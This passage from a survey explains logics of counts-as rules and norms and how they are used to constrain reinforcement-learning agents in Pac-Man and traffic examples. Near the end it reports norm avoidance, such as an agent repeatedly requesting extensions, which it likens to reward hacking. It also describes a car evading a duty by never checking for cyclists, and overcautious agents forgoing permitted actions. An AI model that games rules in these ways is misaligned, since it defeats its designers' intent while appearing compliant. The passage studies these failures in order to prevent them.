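In 1996 Jones and Sergot published the first formal logic of these rules. They write A ⇒s B for "A counts as B in institution s". Apart from allowing logically equivalent sentences to replace each other, the conditional has three main principles:

- If A counts as B and A counts as C, then A counts as B ∧ C.
- If A counts as C and B counts as C, then A ∨ B counts as C.
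- If A counts as B and B counts as C, then A counts as C (transitivity).

Ross's 40 rules follow from the 13 by transitivity. If a purchase counts as acquiring ownership, and acquiring ownership counts as acquiring the right to sell, then a purchase counts as acquiring the right to sell.

A second operator, Ds, means "it is a constraint of institution s that". It obeys the same principles K and D as obligation in SDL, so an institution cannot have contradictory constraints. Two schemas connect it to the conditional:

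- (A ⇒s B) → Ds(A → B). Every counts-as rule is also a constraint of the institution.
- (A ⇒s B) → (A → DsA). If A counts as something in the institution and A happens, the institution recognises that A has happened.

Let p be "the officer pronounces the couple married", m "the couple are married" and s the state. The marriage then follows in seven steps:

1. p ⇒s m. This is the state's rule.
2. p. The officer makes the declaration.
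3. Ds(p → m), from step 1 and the schema about constraints.
4. p → Dsp, from step 1 and the schema about recognition.
5. Dsp, from steps 2 and 4.
6. Dsp → Dsm, from step 3 and principle K.
7. Dsm. According to the state, the couple are married.

The conclusion is Dsm rather than m, so the same couple can be married according to the state and unmarried according to a church.

Jones and Sergot leave out some principles that look harmless. One is strengthening the antecedent, which would let us infer "A and B counts as C" from "A counts as C". Suppose officer x has the power to marry a couple by performing rite R, so that ExR ⇒s m, and y induces x to perform it, so that EyExR. Since nobody can bring about something that does not happen, EyExR is equivalent to "x performs the rite, and y brought that about". Strengthening the antecedent would therefore give EyExR ⇒s m, and y's act of persuasion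 would count as marrying the couple. Jones and Sergot reject this because institutional power does not pass to whoever influences its holder. The couple are still married, because x performed the rite and the original rule applies.

They also reject weakening the consequent. The officer's declaration counts as a means of marrying the couple, but it would be bizarre to infer that it also counts as a means of ensuring that either the couple are married or Nixon is impeached. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, object that Ds brings back a similar problem. If the institution recognises that somebody has made a bid, it follows that, within the institution, the person has either made a bid or drunk some water. This problem seems less serious, because the inference only draws a useless conclusion from a fact that already holds and does not give anybody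 a new power.

### Counts-as as classification

Davide Grossi, John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum start from a simpler idea, that counts-as statements classify things. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The many faces of counts-as*, distinguish three readings. Sileno, Boer and van Engers, in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, illustrate Grossi's approach with a ban on vehicles in parks:

- Classificatory: bikes are conveyances that transport people or goods. This is true whatever the park's rules are.
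- Proper classificatory: under the park's rules, bikes count as vehicles. This is true in that context but not in general.
- Constitutive: under the park's rules, conveyances that transport people or goods count as vehicles. This is one of the rules that define the context.

The constitutive rule and the general fact about bikes together imply that bikes count as vehicles in the park, so the ban applies to them.

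Formally, a context is a set of possible situations, and A counts as B, in the classificatory sense, if B holds in every situation in the set where A holds. Strengthening the antecedent is then valid, because if all bikes are vehicles, all red bikes are vehicles. Similarly, in the wedding example, the couple are married in every situation in which y induces the officer to perform the rite. This is true but gives y no power, because it classifies situations without specifying whose act created the marriage. This reading is therefore suitable for deciding whether a bike is a vehicle, but does not on its own express the power to marry a couple that a registrar has and a guest lacks.

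On the proper classificatory reading, by contrast, strengthening fails, because "bikes that are vehicles are vehicles" is true everywhere and so is not specific to the park. Reflexivity, the principle that A counts as A, fails for the same reason. Transitivity also fails, because it would imply that A counts as A whenever A counts as B and B counts as A.

Grossi and colleagues also draw a different conclusion from the officer's declaration. They derive m itself, but only for situations in which the state's rules are in force. Jones and Sergot derive Dsm from the declaration and the counts-as rule, without assuming that the state's rules are in force. Emiliano Lorini and colleagues later added the condition that a counts-as rule holds only if every group of people acting as members of the institution accepts it.

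### A wedding under threat

Suppose the couple threaten to kill the officer unless the officer marries them. Jones and Sergot's derivation is still valid, because none of its seven steps depends on what else is true. Adding a rule that a declaration under threat counts as no marriage leads to a contradiction, because Dsm and Ds¬m then both follow, which principle D rules out. The drafter could add "and nobody has threatened the officer" to the original rule, but would have to add a similar condition for every other possible exception.

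Governatori and Rotolo use defeasible rules instead. Their own examples are auctions and invoices, but Grossi and Jones adapt the method to the wedding:

- r1: if the officer makes the declaration, the couple are married.
- r2: if the officer makes the declaration under threat, they are not married.
- r2 is stronger than r1.

The program reaches a conclusion only if the conditions of a supporting rule hold and each opposing rule either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger one. Here both rules apply and r2 is stronger, so the couple are not married. Without the threat, only r1 applies, so they are married.

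The same method handles delegation. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, a company's finance department must prepare an invoice before goods can be shipped, but it can delegate this to the shipping department. When a shipping clerk signs the invoice for a standard order, this counts as the finance department preparing it. A stronger rule blocks that result for special orders, which finance has to process itself. The shipping department gets its power from a rule, which the person who merely induced the officer to perform the rite lacked.

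Governatori and Rotolo prove that a program can compute all the conclusions in time at most proportional to the number of rules times the number of basic statements and actions times the number of agents. They call this linear time, although doubling all three numbers multiplies the bound by eight. This is still very fast for a logic with operators for action. They had not implemented the system, but estimated that a prototype would take a few hundred lines of Python.

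### The dispute over transitivity

Governatori and Rotolo accept reflexivity and reject transitivity for the counting-as relation, while Jones and Sergot do the opposite. Jones and Sergot compare counting-as to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of how one act generates another, as when raising a hand generates a bid. One act can generate a second that generates a third, which supports transitivity, but an act does not generate itself. Governatori and Rotolo treat counting-as as classification, so a bid counts as a bid.

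Reflexivity and transitivity together would rule out exceptions, such as a declaration under threat not counting as a marriage. By reflexivity, a declaration under threat counts as a declaration under threat, and therefore as a declaration. Since a declaration counts as a marriage, transitivity would make a declaration under threat count as a marriage too. A weaker principle called cut therefore replaces transitivity. Under cut, if A counts as B, and A and B together count as C, then A counts as C.

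The choice matters less in practice than it may seem. A defeasible program still infers a claim from a loan and a duty to pay from the claim, unless an exception blocks one of the steps. It does not combine these steps into a new rule without exceptions. Jones and Sergot can safely keep transitivity because their logic has neither reflexivity nor weakening of the consequent, but they still need another way to handle the case of the threatened officer. The defeasible version is better for a program that has to apply real legislation.

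### When the hand goes down

Sileno and colleagues argue that conditionals cannot fully capture constitutive rules, whichever principles they obey. When a bidder raises a hand and then lowers it, the bid remains. The conditional "if the hand is up, there is a bid" cannot explain why, because the hand is no longer up. Rules such as "bikes count as vehicles" do not have this problem, since a bike is a vehicle for as long as it is a bike.

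Reading the condition as "the bidder has raised a hand" does not help much, because that stays true forever. The bid would then never end, and by the same reasoning a marriage could never end in divorce. Sileno and colleagues therefore represent such rules with Petri nets, diagrams in which events add and remove tokens that stand for facts. Raising the hand adds a token for the bid, which stays until another event removes it.

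Their objection is convincing against conditionals that do not mention time or events. It is weaker against logic in general, since they acknowledge that conditionals can deal with change with suitable machinery. One example is the event calculus, whose rules specify which facts an event starts and which it ends.

Sileno and colleagues also treat power as a disposition. A registrar has the power to marry people even when not using it, just as sugar is soluble even when dry. They define institutional power as a disposition to create, change or destroy institutional facts. They recognise that this definition includes breaking the law, because an offence changes the offender's legal position. Lawyers would not normally call that a power. Jones and Sergot's conditional does not separate offences from exercises of power either, because "taking the book counts as theft" has the same form as "raising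 a hand counts as a bid". Alexander Boer, one of Sileno's co-authors, separates them by whether the person acts in order to bring about the legal change, as a bidder does and a thief does not.

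## Can these logics specify norms for autonomous agents?

A program that applies library rules to borrowers only has to reach the right verdicts. An autonomous agent also has to choose its actions, so its designer must decide whether the agent should be able to break the rules.

### Blocking violations or punishing them

A normative multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact under explicit norms. Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and Harko Verhagen defined the term in 2006 with two conditions: the agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and the system specifies how, and how far, they can change them.

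A library can enforce a rule in two ways. It can make a violation impossible, as when a self-service machine refuses to issue a seventh book. Researchers call this regimentation. It can also leave the violation possible and punish it, as with a fine for overdue books. Regimentation needs no detection or fines, but it only works for acts that pass through the system, so the machine cannot make a student return a book by Friday. Regimentation also prevents justified violations, as when a locked door keeps people inside during a fire.

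*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), a volume from a seminar of about forty specialists at Schloss Dagstuhl, gives the general argument for using norms. Designers want agents to be autonomous but also want the system as a whole to behave well. Human societies manage this with norms, which influence people without physically constraining them.

Alexander Artikis, Marek Sergot and Jeremy Pitt turned the idea into executable specifications of agent societies. The specifications distinguish between institutionalised power, permission and practical ability, and they include sanctions. A program computes each agent's current powers and duties from a record of what the agents have done. One of the researchers' examples is a protocol in which agents bid for tasks.

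### From facts to duties in two stages

An agent in such a system often has to derive a duty from a brute fact by way of an institutional fact. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000, suits this task. It represents a norm as a pair of a condition and a consequence, and computes which consequences a set of facts triggers. In an auction, a first stage classifies facts using the pair (raised hand, bid). The resulting bid then triggers the pair (bid, duty to honour it) in a second stage.

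Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, work through a similar case about a fenced field. The first stage has one rule, that a fenced field counts as property. The second stage has three:

- If the field is property, nobody should enter it.
- If it is property and somebody enters it, this is a violation.
- If it is property and there is a violation, there should be a sanction.

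Suppose the field has a fence and somebody enters it. The first stage returns only "property". It does not repeat the facts that went in, because Boella and van der Torre want its output to consist of legal categories, and a fence is not one. If "property" were the only input to the second stage, the program would derive the duty to stay out but would miss the violation, since it would have no information that anyone had entered. The brute facts therefore have to be passed on explicitly. With F for the facts, C for the counts-as rules and R for the regulative rules, the full calculation is

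out(R, out(C, F) ∪ F).

The second stage now receives the fence, the entry and the property, and returns the duty, the violation and the sanction. It does not return "somebody enters"; if it did, trespassing would become a goal of the system.

Boella and van der Torre count something as an obligation only if a sanction backs it and the agent dislikes the sanction. They illustrate this with a single example, in which one potential trespasser wants to enter a field but wants even more to avoid punishment. The normative system has to decide whether to recognise a violation and whether to punish it, so the agent can try to predict whether it will get away with trespassing.

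### Filtering an agent's moves

Agents that learn are harder to govern, because nobody writes down what they will do. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total numerical reward. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added rules to such an agent in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). They tested it on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The "vegan" version of the game forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts, which he can normally do for extra points after eating a "power pellet".

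The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic and checks each move before the agent makes it:

1. It translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts.
2. It works out which moves count as eating a ghost. If a vulnerable ghost is within reach to the north, moving north does.
3. From the ban on eating ghosts, a theorem prover derives a ban on moving north.
4. The agent chooses the move it rates highest among those that remain.

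If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor picks the one with the best balance of rules kept over rules broken.

Neufeld and colleagues ran each version for 100 games. Without the supervisor, the agent ate about 1.7 ghosts per game and won 87% of its games. With the vegan rule, it ate none and won 92%. Its average score fell from about 1,504 to 1,212, mostly because ghosts are worth a lot of points.

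A "vegetarian" version, which forbids eating blue ghosts but no others, still had a violation. The supervisor's reports showed that such failures occurred in a few places in the maze. In one kind of case, Pac-Man reached a power pellet and the blue ghost at the same moment. The ghost was not yet vulnerable when the supervisor checked the move, so the rule did not apply. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule against entering the dangerous places, and the next 100 games had no violations. This shows how readable rules help a designer find and repair a fault without retraining the agent. The evidence that the repair worked is weak, because the earlier average of 0.01 blue ghosts eaten per game amounts to one ghost in 100 games. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that Pac-Man offers little scope for meaningful ethical norms.

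### Penalties during training

The supervisor works much like regimentation. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) builds the other approach, sanctions, into the agent's training. A restraining bolt monitors events and changes the agent's reward when a specified condition holds. Earlier bolts rewarded good behaviour, but an agent also counts as complying with a norm when the norm does not currently apply, so it can collect rewards simply by making the game last longer. The 2024 version instead subtracts points for violations.

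The programmer writes each violation in temporal logic, for example "at some point Pac-Man eats a blue or an orange ghost", and writes a permission as an exception to such a condition. The formulas contain no obligation operator, and the program does not derive one obligation from another. The same method of defining breach directly worked for overdue library books. The programmer can still use deontic logic to identify which cases to distinguish, such as exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations.

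AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes the 2024 restraining bolts as unwieldy because programmers had to find the right size for penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changed. The 2025 version treats each norm as a separate objective and calculates the penalties needed to enforce a strict order of priority.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, found two problems with this approach. The calculation had needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for just two norms, and strict priority can produce absurd behaviour. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk of collision. They therefore let a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a slight deterioration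 on a major one, and searched for suitable penalties by training many agents.

They used neural networks and a Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. One rule forbids eating ghosts. Another, which conflicts with it and has higher priority, requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. A contrary-to-duty rule requires it to give up a turn after eating a ghost. For one of their two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the averages were:

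| Rules in force | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which the 100-point rule was broken | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| The same, and give up a turn after eating one | 1.10 | 3% | 90% | 1,030 |

In the third row, the best an agent can do is eat exactly one ghost per game, and the PPO agents came close. They also almost always gave up their turn when they should have. These are good results on problems that standard deontic logic can't handle.

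The results depend heavily on the learning algorithm, however. With deep Q-networks, the other algorithm, agents facing the two conflicting rules broke the 100-point rule in 41% of games and won 18%. When the agents had to learn from images of the game instead of a prepared list of features, training on the conflicting rules failed because the penalty for missing the deadline comes too long after the moves that caused it.

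A count of violations can also hide overcaution. Without rules, PPO agents ate about 1.8 blue ghosts per game. When a rule forbade eating orange ghosts but explicitly permitted eating blue ones, the agents rarely broke it, but they ate only 0.7 blue ghosts per game. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

### Obeying the letter of a norm

Both methods react to violations, so an agent can defeat them by getting round a rule's purpose without formally violating the rule. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, DEON 2025) calls this norm avoidance.

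Defeasible rules are valuable because they can represent exceptions, but an agent may exploit any exception to avoid an obligation. Suppose an agent gains from keeping a library book and loses points if the book is overdue. If borrowers can request extensions, the agent may learn to request one every Friday so that the book is never overdue. There would then be no violation for a supervisor to block or a restraining bolt to punish.

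Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, compares the problem to reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score highly. Alcaraz proposes several countermeasures and tests them in settings that vary whether the agent or an outside event switches the norm off, and whether the agent could have reached its goal with the norm still in force. These differences matter because a borrower whose loan the librarian extends unasked has not avoided a norm. A rule-checker given only the current facts cannot distinguish such cases from avoidance, because the difference depends on how the exception came about and what else the agent could have done.

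### Norms that depend on what the agent believes

Unlike a Pac-Man program, which has complete information about where the ghosts are, a car on a road has incomplete information about other road users. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) proposes a logic for agents with incomplete information ("doxastic" means "about belief"). To keep the logic simple, the paper applies obligation and prohibition only to single statements, not to combinations such as "return the book or burn it". Ross's puzzle therefore cannot arise, and conflicting duties do not cause a contradiction.

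In one example, an emergency vehicle approaches a car from behind. The car ought to move right to let it pass, but must not do so if a cyclist is there. The penalty is 1 point for failing to move and 2 for endangering a cyclist. The car has no belief about whether a cyclist is there. It assumes the worst case, in which the penalty is 2 points for moving and 1 for staying, so it stays. If there is no cyclist, moving would have been better.

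Engesser and Ciabattoni then rewrite the norms so that they refer to the car's beliefs:

- Move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and you have ruled out a cyclist.
- Do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist.

The two norms no longer conflict, and staying now carries no penalty. More generally, if norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are true, the best decision given the agent's beliefs is provably also the best given the facts. A program can then find that decision by translating the problem into a standard optimisation problem for which fast software exists.

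Part of this agreement comes from changing the norms. Under the new version, a car can avoid the norm by never checking for cyclists, and so block every ambulance without committing a violation. The logic cannot express a duty to have a belief, so a designer would have to add a separate duty to check. The paper contains definitions, proofs and the one traffic example, but Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented or tested the method.

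### Who writes the rules?

All these proposals start from norms that somebody has already formalised. Alcaraz notes that users often have to write these norms by hand, and that finding all the reasons for an exception, or for an exception to an exception, can be harder still. He therefore adds an algorithm that extracts these reasons from data.

Language models offer another way to reduce the work. Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, used one to translate 81 pages of policies from the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand. The model first sorts sentences into obligations, permissions, prohibitions and sentences that are not rules. It then turns "Students must register before classes begin" into a formula:

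∀x (Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes))).

A conventional program converts the formula into a check that goes through the institute's records and reports any student with no registration. A full run took 35 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Fariba Sadri had needed two months to formalize most of the British Nationality Act by hand.

The results were not reliable enough for work like Sadri's. Of the 443 rules found, the model assigned 87% to the right type and produced a well-formed formula for 79%. It misclassified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, its score for recognising permissions fell to 0.04 out of 1. Leases often use "shall be entitled to" to give a tenant permission, and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so these figures do not show what the best models of 2026 could do.

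Kaewsawee and colleagues also checked whether the policies needed higher-order logic. First-order logic can generalise about things, such as all students, while higher-order logic can also generalise about properties or rules. An automatic search for six signs of higher-order logic found none in the 443 rules. One of the researchers then read the 92 rules that the model had failed to formalise and found none either. Statistically, probably fewer than 0.7% of the rules in this collection need higher-order logic, provided the search did not miss any.

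This is evidence that real policies do not need exotic quantifiers, but it does not settle whether they need a better deontic logic than SDL, whose axioms PolicyKG adopts. Exceptions and broken duties cause problems for SDL even in very short examples without quantifiers. PolicyKG records 12 cases in which one rule overrides another, but leaves the reasoning about them to a later program.

Modal words can mislead larger models too. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added words such as "must" or "should" to everyday sentences that express no obligation, and asked models whether the original and altered sentences were "deontic". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones as deontic. It also recognised only 6% of the sentences that described duties without using a modal word.

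Some of this effect is reasonable, since "you must take an umbrella" does sound more like a duty than "you take an umbrella". People also reacted to the wording, but less strongly. Their average rating of the everyday sentences rose from 1.9 to 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9. Park and colleagues report that giving models worked examples together with explicit reasoning reduces the bias. When translating law, a model with this bias would turn "shall be a British citizen" into a duty, which is the mistake about surface wording that Jones and Sergot warned against in 1992.

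### Are explicit norms worth the trouble?

The best argument for explicit norms is that people can inspect them. When the Pac-Man supervisor blocks a move, its proof identifies the rule responsible. Alcaraz points out that the designer of an agent trained only on rewards may not know which norm the agent favours in a conflict, or whether it can break one deliberately. Laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require transparency.

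How much of this benefit remains depends on where the norms are in the system. The supervisor applies its rules before every move, so a designer can change a rule and see the effect at once. With a restraining bolt, the rules explain the penalties, but a neural network selects the moves. The bolt's rules can identify which norm the agent broke but not why, and adding a norm requires retraining the agent.

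Vague terms are a problem for these logics. Australia's road rules say that a driver must not overtake unless the driver can do so "safely". Guido Governatori and colleagues have encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, which handles their exceptions well. But something else has to decide whether overtaking is safe before the logic can apply the rule. If a programmer replaces "safely" with a minimum distance, the car follows the programmer's interpretation, which a court may not share. Writing the distance as an explicit rule at least lets others see that interpretation.

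A similar gap exists for plainer facts. The 2026 Pac-Man agents received correct labels for events such as eating a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues warn that a component recognising such events from images would make mistakes, causing undeserved penalties and missed violations.

The largest set of norms in their experiments has three members. Each added norm multiplies the number of situations the agent must distinguish, and the search for penalties takes a lot of computation. The search trained 500 agents for each set of norms. In the longest runs, each agent took about five hours of processor time, for a total of about 2,500 hours. They expect the search to handle more norms and plan to try it on autonomous driving. So far, the tests of norm-guided learning described here have used games and small simulated worlds, such as Pac-Man and Alcaraz's taxi simulations.
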